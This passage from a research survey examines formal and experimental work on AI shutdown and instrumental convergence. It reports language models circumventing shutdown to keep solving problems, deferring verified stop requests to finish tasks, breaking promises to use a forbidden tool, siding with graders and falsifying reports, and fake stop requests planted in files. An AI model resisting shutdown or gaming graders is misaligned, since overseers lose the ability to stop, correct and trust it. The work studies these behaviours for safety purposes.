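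The method still requires someone to choose the variables. If a utility is missing from the model, the method labels the variables that lead directly to it as utilities. For example, survival looks like a robot's final goal if we record whether it stays on but not how many facts it discovers, and like a means to discovering facts if we record both. The distinction between final and instrumental goals, which is central to instrumental convergence, can therefore depend on what the experimenter measured.

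*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the broader claim that a system can count as an agent under one plausible choice of causal variables and not under another. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. For shutdown, whether the robot counts as an agent matters less than how it behaves. If it copies itself whenever someone repairs its switch, it does so under either choice of variables.

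The method can also miss the behaviour designers worry about. A trained policy that no longer learns usually won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process, not the resulting policy, as the agent. A robot with a fixed habit of guarding its off switch might therefore fail their test of agency and still be hard to turn off.

The off-switch game causes a different problem, because one of the five assumptions excludes separate agents with the same utility. When Kenton and colleagues apply their method to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, it assigns every decision to a single agent. Hammond and colleagues can draw the human and the robot as two players with one utility node, but they must know in advance that there are two.

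## Learning theory: what guarantees on performance and training imply

Learning theorists usually start with a system's performance or training and work out what else must be true of it. For the coherence argument, they can ask what a system must know to do well at many tasks. For instrumental convergence, they can count only the goals that training leaves open. For corrigibility, they can check what a robot learns from being stopped.

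### A model of the world from low regret

Coherence theorems start from axioms about preferences, while *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) starts from performance. It proves that an agent that still makes good decisions after many kinds of change to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one utility. An experimenter can intervene on any variable in the environment, or choose at random between several interventions. The agent knows what the experimenter did and must decide well without further training.

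Suppose the robot can act or stay off, and its action is again worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The experimenter announces that she will make the action bad with probability q and otherwise leave it unchanged. The chance of a good action is now 0.6(1 − q). An optimal robot acts while this is above 1/2, so it stops acting when q passes 1/6. Anyone who knows the payoffs and sees the robot switch at that point can calculate its original probability as 0.5/(1 − 1/6) = 0.6.

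With enough of these tests, Richens and Everitt recover the arrows and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. The proof covers almost all environments, except those where the numbers happen to cancel out. If the agent has a small regret, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to it, and the observer may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

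The theorem assumes that the utility function is known. If the loss from a bad action were 20 instead of 10, the same switch at 1/6 would imply that the robot's original probability was 0.8. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, so it doesn't cover a robot that can tamper with its switch, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

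Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, let the agent influence its environment. They use a Markov decision process without rewards, in which the agent sees the full state, the rules never change, and there is a way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of things to achieve or a choice between several sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either complete a repair step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth,

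P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability).

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer who gives the agent different goals and watches what it does can estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is to set goals for which the best first action depends on the probability we want to learn. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We tell the robot to pull the lever ten times and give it two ways to succeed. It can beep first, in which case the door must open at most r times, or flash a light first, in which case the door must open more than r times. If r is 6, the door opens at most r times with probability 35%, so a competent robot flashes. If r is 7, the probability is 62%, so it beeps. We can infer from this change in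 the robot's choice that the lever works about 70% of the time.

The bound depends heavily on depth. For an event with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Depth of goals | Failure rate of 10% | Failure rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error of 0.71 is too large to be informative, but a robot that meets this standard for goals a thousand steps deep must contain accurate information, even if it is unreliable. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be large relative to their small probability.

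A robot with only immediate goals needs no such model. To open the door immediately, it has to identify the lever as its best option, but it doesn't have to estimate whether the lever works 70% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't usefully narrow down these probabilities by observing an optimal agent that has only immediate goals.

They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error when the agents did well on average.

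### Beliefs without stable goals

Savage's theorem also attributes probabilities to an agent, but these are whatever probabilities make its choices look rational. Richens and colleagues point out that we may be able to assign a world model and a utility function to a robot that moves at random, even though it has learned nothing. Their method recovers the environment's actual probabilities, because the agent couldn't succeed so widely without information about them.

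However, the method doesn't produce a utility function. The goal is an input, so the same robot will open the door or keep it shut, depending on its instructions. The theorem doesn't specify what the robot would do without instructions, or whether it would resist a change to them. The learning theorem therefore supports attributing beliefs about the world to an agent, but not the stable preferences over outcomes that Savage's theorem also attributes to it.

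Low regret still constrains how the robot behaves while it has a goal. Suppose it succeeds if nobody presses its button, and tampering cuts the chance of a press from 40% to 10%. Tampering then raises its chance of success from 60% to 90%. Since 60% is only two thirds of 90%, a robot with a failure rate below one third can't always leave the button alone. Requiring competence at every goal may therefore mean requiring the robot to resist shutdown for some goals.

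The theorem doesn't cover this example if shutdown is permanent, because a robot that is off for good can't reach any other state. If someone can always switch the robot back on, and its goal has no deadline, shutdown may only delay the robot. The assumptions the proof needs therefore remove much of the usual reason to resist shutdown.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and that see only part of the state. For agents that randomise, the result requires a failure rate below one half, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose between beeping and flashing can succeed at least half as often as the best policy without knowing anything about the lever.

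Under the extension, even if every state looks the same to the robot, it can achieve these goals by moving at random until it has pulled the lever often enough. It needs knowledge only for its first move, when it decides whether to beep or flash. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and might fail if taking longer counts against the agent.

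The goals in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities, so it isn't surprising that a robot that does well at them must contain the answers. Richens and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. Still, Cifuentes shows that for deterministic agents the goals can be simple, with just two alternative sequences, such as "the door opens every time in three pulls" or "the door stays shut every time in five pulls".

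### Guarantees without a single probability distribution

An agent can also have performance guarantees without settling on a single probability distribution. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set. Its regret is the gap between the utility it gets and the most that any policy could guarantee if the hypothesis is true. Under suitable conditions, a learner's average regret shrinks towards zero if the world fits one of its hypotheses, even if much of the world is too complicated for it to model.

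Suppose the robot's hypothesis is that each action has a 40% to 80% chance of being good. Acting guarantees an average of 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, staying off guarantees 0, and waiting for a human who is always right guarantees 4. An infra-Bayesian robot therefore waits. It can expect an average of at least 4 whether the true chance is 50%, 70% or constantly changing within that range.

This is compatible with the world-model theorems of Richens and colleagues, which require an agent to do nearly as well as possible in its actual environment, for many goals. The infra-Bayesian standard is lower, so a robot can meet it without knowing where in the range the true probability lies.

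The robot's preferences are complete, but they violate independence. The robot declines a bet that pays 11 if the action is good and costs 10 if it is bad, because the bet is worth −1.6 when the probability that the action is good is 40%. It also declines the opposite bet, which pays 11 if the action is bad and costs 10 if it is good, because that bet is worth −5.8 when the probability is 80%. An expected utility maximiser with a single probability would accept at least one of these bets.

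If the robot knew it would be offered both bets, it would accept both, because together they pay 1 for certain. For each problem taken separately, the complete class theorem can supply a probability that justifies the robot's choice, but no single probability justifies all its choices. Good guarantees therefore don't require the kind of agent that coherence arguments predict. A drawback is that the robot may decline free information in some situations, as Neth argued about agents with a range of probabilities.

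### Goals that training leaves open

In their power-seeking theorems, Turner and colleagues count over every goal an agent could have. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training has not ruled out.

Krakovna and Kramar suppose that an agent behaves optimally in every state it visits during training. Many reward functions could make that behaviour optimal. They call these the training-compatible goal set. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns one goal from the set, with every goal equally likely. They then place the agent in an unfamiliar state where it can shut down or continue. Every state it can reach from there is also new.

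The main step is to swap two rewards. Suppose shutting down is best according to the robot's goal. Let R(off) be the reward for being off, which the robot receives once, and let R(w) be the reward for a new workshop that it can keep revisiting. V is the expected number of visits to the workshop, with later visits discounted, and it exceeds 1 if the robot is patient enough. All rewards are zero or positive. Since shutting down is best,

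R(off) > V·R(w) ≥ R(w).

After the swap, going to the workshop is worth V·R(off) and shutting down is worth R(w), so the robot stays on. The new goal is still compatible with training, because the robot never visited either state during training and their rewards had no effect on its behaviour. If there are n such places to swap with, each goal that favours shutting down has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of training-compatible goals favour staying on.

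The swap is least convincing if the robot could have reached the new states during training. If it could have gone to the workshop but never did, its behaviour may be evidence that it doesn't value the workshop highly.

The result also depends on how the model rewards being off. Suppose the robot can go straight to any of three new rooms and stay there. The theorem guarantees that staying on is best for at least 75% of goals. But with a discount factor of 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward per step, while being off is rewarded only once. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is best for only one goal in 4,000. If being off were rewarded at every step, as in the model of Turner and colleagues, shutting down would be best for one goal in four.

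The requirement that rewards be non-negative matters for the same reason. Suppose V is 10, being off has a reward of −1, and the workshop has a reward of −2. The robot shuts down, since −1 is better than the −20 from ten visits to the workshop. It also shuts down if the two rewards are swapped, since −2 is better than −10. Adding 3 to both original rewards makes them 2 for being off and 1 for the workshop. The robot then stays on, because ten visits to the workshop total 10.

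Adding 3 didn't change the differences in reward between states. It changed the decision only because the robot collects the extra reward once if it shuts down and repeatedly if it stays on. If the robot also collected reward at every step while off, adding a constant wouldn't change the decision. The informal argument for instrumental convergence includes no zero point for reward, so this part of the result is an artifact of the formalism.

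### Are all compatible goals equally likely?

Thorstad objects to treating every training-compatible goal as equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children. If training gives no information about new states, each extra option makes walking away less likely. But someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal this snake either.

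Thorstad argues that AI models also learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. He adds that "equally likely" needs a more precise definition when there are infinitely many possible reward functions.

The reward swap works because the model gives each new state its own reward, independent of the rewards in other states. Suppose instead that the robot's reward is a for each box it moves and b for complying with a request to stop. If training included many such requests, it may have determined the size of b relative to a. In that case, we can't freely swap the rewards for complying and refusing in a new room, because the same b applies there. If training included no such requests, b could have almost any value.

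Thorstad's objection therefore defeats the equal weighting, but training may still not determine how a robot values features that never varied independently in training, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Thorstad accepts that more experience with shutdown requests and catastrophic risks might make systems safer, but says the theorem doesn't show that current training provides too little of it.

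He also expects broader training to reduce such mistakes. In a companion paper, Thorstad contrasts GPT-4o with an agent that learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The refusal is evidence that the model understood the moral issue, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave as an agent with a task to finish.

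### Is reward what a trained agent pursues?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns some reward function, though not necessarily the one its trainers used. In the 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner, the lead author of the original power-seeking theorems, questioned inferring an agent's goals from its training rewards. He argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent need not want reward or even represent it.

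*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a general warning against inferring things about trained policies from optimal ones. It also observes that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem replaces one idealised assumption, that the agent is optimal for a random reward, with another, that training gives the agent a compatible goal.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) quotes an example from Turner's post in which an AI has a computation that activates a grabbing routine whenever it detects trash near the centre of its visual field. A robot like this could tidy a room without wanting it to be tidy. Betley suspects that the usual vocabulary for describing language models is holding back alignment research, and that terms closer to how training works might serve better.

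The difference matters for shutdown. A robot trained to push aside anything that blocks its arm might push away a hand reaching for the off switch, even if it has no preference about staying on. Another might drive to its dock whenever a light comes on, and so comply with shutdown without valuing compliance. We can't determine how likely either habit is by counting reward functions.

### Which traits training spreads

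One way to study these habits is to track how common each one becomes. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, training makes each behaviour more or less common in proportion to its reward w. If z records whether a behaviour has some trait, the average of z changes by

Cov(w, z) / (average w).

Suppose the robot guards its switch in 20% of training runs. The average reward is 12 in these runs and 10 in the others, perhaps because the robot is also more persistent when it guards the switch. The overall average is 10.4 and the covariance between guarding and reward is 0.32, so guarding becomes about 3 percentage points more common. Guarding can spread this way even if it does nothing to increase the reward.

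*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates the effect in a small artificial system. The reward depended on an underlying quality of each action, and a constructed trait correlated with this quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action had the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team tested it on several training pipelines and models. Most arguments about why traits spread are still qualitative, and the team hopes that measurements will give researchers common ground for testing these arguments.

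*Physics of RL*, a forum post, describes a toy model of when training favours reasoning about how to get reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. Researchers have measured reward-seeking in real models, and *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes it more likely to emerge. In the toy model, sufficiently varied training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start.

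A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that in each environment, reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times weaker than a habit that works only there. Each round of training doubles the strength of every strategy that works in that round's environment. After 20 rounds in one environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still 1,000 times stronger. If we divide the rounds evenly between two environments, each habit doubles only 10 times while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, so they end up about equal. With four environments, reward-seeking ends up about 33 times stronger than each habit.

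If this is right, Turner's objection applies better to narrow training than to training on many different tasks. The models also improve on the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely, because researchers can measure how common a trait is and how it correlates with reward. But those measurements come from training situations, so to predict what the robot will do in a completely new room, we still need to know whether the same trait will appear there.

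### Learning to ignore interruptions

Training can also teach a robot to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a human stops the robot and brings it in. The designers still want it to value outdoor work, but it may learn from the interruptions that it does better indoors.

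Suppose sorting earns 6 and fetching earns 10. A human interrupts half of all trips outside by making the robot return with nothing. Whether it keeps going out depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

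Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot takes next

Without discounting (γ = 1), fetching has a value of 10 once the robot is outside, and returning has a value of 0. Q-learning uses the higher of these, so it assigns going out a value of 10, however often the human interrupts. Sarsa uses the robot's actual next action, which is fetching half the time and returning half the time. It therefore assigns going out a value of 5, and the robot learns to stay indoors and sort boxes for 6.

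Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them. They prove that Q-learning has this property, provided the interruptions leave the learner enough opportunities to try every action in every state. Standard Sarsa doesn't, but a small change fixes it. The modified version updates its value estimates using the action the learner's own policy would have chosen, instead of the action the human forced.

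Whether the robot learns to ignore interruptions or to avoid them depends on how it records them. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* notes that methods like this one treat interruptions as changes to the agent's own actions, not as events in its environment. In the example, the robot records that it chose to return. If it instead recorded that it tried to fetch a box and ended up back indoors half the time, Q-learning would value fetching at 5 and also learn to stay inside.

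A robot that ignores interruptions has no reason to give up reward to prevent them. Suppose locking the human out of the yard would lose the robot 1 point. Q-learning assigns going out a value of 10 without the lock and 9 with it, so the robot doesn't use the lock. This resembles Hudson's method, which rewards a robot as if it had refused to shut down. It also has the same limit, because if using the lock didn't lose any points, the robot would be indifferent about using it.

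Accepting shutdown requires more than Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee. In their model, interruptions force the robot to take particular actions, after which it continues learning, and there is no permanent shutdown state. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it does not limit how the robot behaves while it is still learning. It gives the robot no reason to repair a broken switch, to be honest with its overseers or to build other machines that accept interruption.

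Ignoring interruptions can conflict with learning from people. The human may have stopped the robot because rain damages it, but the Q-learning robot will go out again the next time it rains. It might learn about rain in some other way, but the method is designed to keep it from treating an interruption as a sign that its action was a mistake. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers because the human's decision reflects whether the action is good.

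### From one setting to a similar one

*Quantifying stability* examines whether agents that shut down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. One result concerns agents that are nearly optimal for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it doesn't "play dead". Settings are similar if their states have similar rewards and similar chances of leading to similar states.

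Playing dead means going to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that the agent can leave. Suppose being off gives a reward of 1 at every step, and we add a standby state that gives 1.0001 and lets the agent restart. With this small change to the model, the agent's best policy is to stay on standby and never shut down. The guarantee therefore requires designers to check that no available state merely resembles shutdown.

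Another result covers systems with a fixed policy, such as language models, when there is a limit on how sharply their outputs can change as their inputs change. The states in the formal model include numerical representations of the text a system receives. The theorem limits how much the probability of shutting down can fall when the text in deployment differs slightly from the text in testing. It doesn't require the system to maximise anything or the researchers to know its reward function.

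These results are compatible with Krakovna and Kramar's example because the stability theorems assume a small change, and the robot in that example faces a large one when it enters a region where every state is new. The theorem for near-optimal agents also requires designers to know what the agent is maximising, so it gives them no guarantee about a robot that learned the wrong goal.

The theorems also require an agent that shuts down. *Quantifying stability* describes one way to get such an agent, taken from earlier work on an ideal agent that knows its environment. Every reward is negative except in the shutdown state, where it is zero. The agent will then try to shut down as soon as possible, which is fairly safe but leaves it no time to do anything useful. Krakovna and Kramar's agent tends to avoid shutdown, partly because they require every reward to be zero or positive.

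## Experiments that test the assumptions of the formal models

The formal results depend on assumptions about what agents prefer, how they respond to requests and what they learn in training. Researchers can test some of these assumptions on small trained agents and on language models. These experiments are often hard to interpret, because behaviour that fits one theory may fit another equally well.

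### Do language models have coherent preferences?

The representation theorems assume preferences that are complete and transitive. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made each model choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". Because the answers varied, they repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. They then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around a mean μ(x), with variance σ²(x), so

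P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are equal, the model chooses each option half the time.

This formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pairwise preference. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

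These results support transitivity, but they provide little evidence about completeness. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for it, and a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it has no preference. A good fit doesn't rule out preferential gaps either. A model might always prefer a Fabergé egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but choose at random between a wedding album and either of them. The formula can fit these choices by giving the album a very large variance.

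According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the results challenge the common assumption that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. But consistent biases would also produce consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that overlapping training data explain why larger models have similar utilities.

They also tested two ideas behind instrumental convergence. They used 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation led to a good or bad ending with some probability. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to where they led, so they treated some things as means to an end. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. However, larger models more strongly opposed outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, while their moderate liking for non-coercive power did not change with size. A count over random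 goals would not predict this difference between coercive and non-coercive power.

Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. The argument for goal preservation predicts this if agents judge the future by their present goals. But a model that dislikes a description of such a future may still do nothing to prevent it, and Mazeika and colleagues found no sign that these models actively resisted changes to their values.

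### Training agents not to care how long they run

Thornley's remedy for the shutdown problem requires a preferential gap between runs of different lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* introduced a way to train for this. An agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid many times, with no memory of earlier rounds. Its reward for a coin worth c in round i is

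λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where n is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose the same run length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and both earlier rounds were long. In the third round, the agent's reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses another long run and by about 1.11 if it chooses a short one. It would get more reward by alternating, but it can't remember what it chose last time. Thornley, Roman and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for this reward chooses each length with equal probability and then collects as much as possible in a run of that length.

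They scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ P(l)·log₂ P(l),

which with two lengths is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the main grid, agents with an ordinary reward had a Neutrality of 0.199, equivalent to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and a Usefulness of 0.936. Agents with the new reward scored 0.995 and 0.900.

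Those agents trained and took their test in the same grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
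| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The agents with the ordinary reward were more useful than the others in the training grids but less useful in the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the other agents from overfitting to the training grids.

A newer version of *Towards shutdownable agents* covers two language models. The researchers trained them to choose between runs whose outcomes were certain, then tested whether they would give up some score to make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised the overall expected score but lowered the expected score for each run length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

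| Measure | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | 0.009 → 0.998 | 0.709 → 0.999 |
| Usefulness | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.944 → 1.000 |
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

The last two rows are relevant to Thornley's theorem that POST, together with other conditions, implies neutrality about lotteries. The trained models satisfied POST almost perfectly on new tasks, but Qwen would give something up to delay its shutdown about 30% of the time if it sampled its answers. So at least one of the other conditions failed, or the models' POST preferences didn't extend to risky choices.

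When delaying shutdown carried no penalty, Qwen was close to indifferent, as the theory predicts. Llama tended not to delay shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every run length. It may have learned something closer to a general rule against interfering with shutdown, which would also rule out tampering that carries no penalty but is not what the theory describes.

A high Neutrality score in one grid doesn't prove that an agent has a preferential gap, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. Results across many prompts are better evidence. In an earlier test, Cullen and colleagues offered a small language model a coin worth 30 to 50 in a short run or a more valuable coin, worth up to 55, in a long run. An indifferent agent should start to favour the long run as its coin becomes more valuable, but the trained model's choice of length stayed close to even on average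 across 1,000 prompts in which the difference between the coins varied. The model always took the best coin for the length it chose.

The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used can't fit perfect POST preferences. If an agent chooses evenly between a long run and each of two short ones, then under the formula all three must have the same mean utility. This implies that the agent also chooses evenly between the two short runs, but a POST agent always takes the better one. Fitting utilities to a model before and after POST training would show whether their method can detect this kind of incompleteness.

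### What happens when someone asks a model to stop

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, each model received a warning that running the command again would shut it down. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) got around the shutdown and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of trials.

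Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its researchers used a stricter standard, under which the model complied only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. They ran 1,000 trials of each version:

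| What they told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown has priority, and how to carry it out | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

In 500 trials of each of the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The clearer instructions both gave shutdown priority and told the model to keep running the command. Gemini had sometimes done nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept shutdown, so part of the improvement came from removing that misunderstanding.

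These effects are hard to explain if a model has a fixed preference for staying on, since a sentence about priorities would not change it. They fit better with Thorstad's model, in which a request can change what a robot believes or which histories it prefers, and with the off-switch game, in which the robot infers what the human wants. Suppose continuing is worth +10 to the user if she wants the problems finished first and −10 if she wants shutdown first. A model that assigns a 90% probability to her wanting them finished will continue. If a clearer instruction lowers this to 10%, the same model will stop.

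Instrumental convergence can also be consistent with the results if the prompt supplies the goal. A model told to finish some problems has a reason to stay on, but telling it that shutdown comes first changes its goal. The last row of the table is therefore more informative than the effects of wording. Models that valued staying on for its own sake should have resisted even after finishing their work, but these models complied, which suggests that staying on was only a means to completing the task. The evidence is limited because Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. It considered this in 33% of its failures to comply without advance instructions and in 89% of its failures after the simple warning.

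### Requests that might be fake

Most formal models of shutdown assume that the robot knows its overseer pressed the button. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it has to check. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to respond. The model could verify a digital signature on the request before deciding. The main experiment had 63,000 trials, covering seven models, six wordings, ten positions in each recording, and 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections of software work.

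Models failed to stop in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. In further experiments the researchers removed the signature check, and also planted fake requests in files and search results that the agent would read. These are the results for Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
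|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that most reliably obeyed real requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. The off-switch game helps explain why. A genuine request is evidence that the robot's action is bad, but a request planted at random is not. A robot that can't tell them apart has to guess how common each is.

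Doubt about the source of a request can't explain every failure. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. These failures made up about 0.9% of all responses in those sessions. Some models wrote that the task came first. Kimi, for example, verified a request but postponed shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its completed fix. Other failures may have been mistakes in choosing a response, since in about 18% of the failures in developer sessions the model agreed to stop but selected the option to defer.

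Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulates its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score. Thornley's first theorem concerns the stage before a shutdown request, when the robot can still affect whether anyone presses the button, so high compliance in *ShutdownMod* is not evidence against the theorem. The experiment also covers only goals given in a model's instructions, not goals it may have acquired in training.

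### Does training teach models to please the grader?

Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal compatible with its training. Two obvious candidates are doing what the developers intended and doing whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both goals lead to the same behaviour.

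Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the company's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the models had no described behaviour to copy.

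The design requires a conflict between the two parties because, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that the others agreed. In that case, a model that started to follow the grader might have been trying to please its users.

The researchers applied the method to four successive versions of o3 from a capabilities training run with no safety training. They began with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. Choices between parties other than the grader changed much less.

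They then gave an early and a late version a task in which the model had to promise not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it. The models broke their promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version would look very honest if tested only under the second belief. A separate test, in which models could falsify reports, showed a similar change between the two versions.

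To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but did less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also considered alternative explanations for the results, including that later versions of o3 had learned the documents' content better, and concluded that none was adequate.

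These findings count against treating all training-compatible goals as equally likely. If they were equally likely, more training would not have shifted the balance between two goals that both stayed compatible with it. But the grader may sometimes have rewarded things the developers didn't want, in which case training would have directly favoured the goal of satisfying the grader. Turner's warning that a trained agent need not want reward still holds, although the late version did act on its beliefs about what would earn reward.

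### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Suppose a model keeps working after someone asks it to stop. A decision theorist can give it a utility function that favours finishing, a game theorist can make it uncertain about what the user wants, and a learning theorist can say that training rewarded finishing. All three descriptions fit the same behaviour, but they predict different responses when something else changes:

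| Why the model might keep working | What should make a difference |
|---|---|
| It wants the task finished | Another system takes over the task |
| It is unsure what the user wants | A verified message that shutdown comes first |
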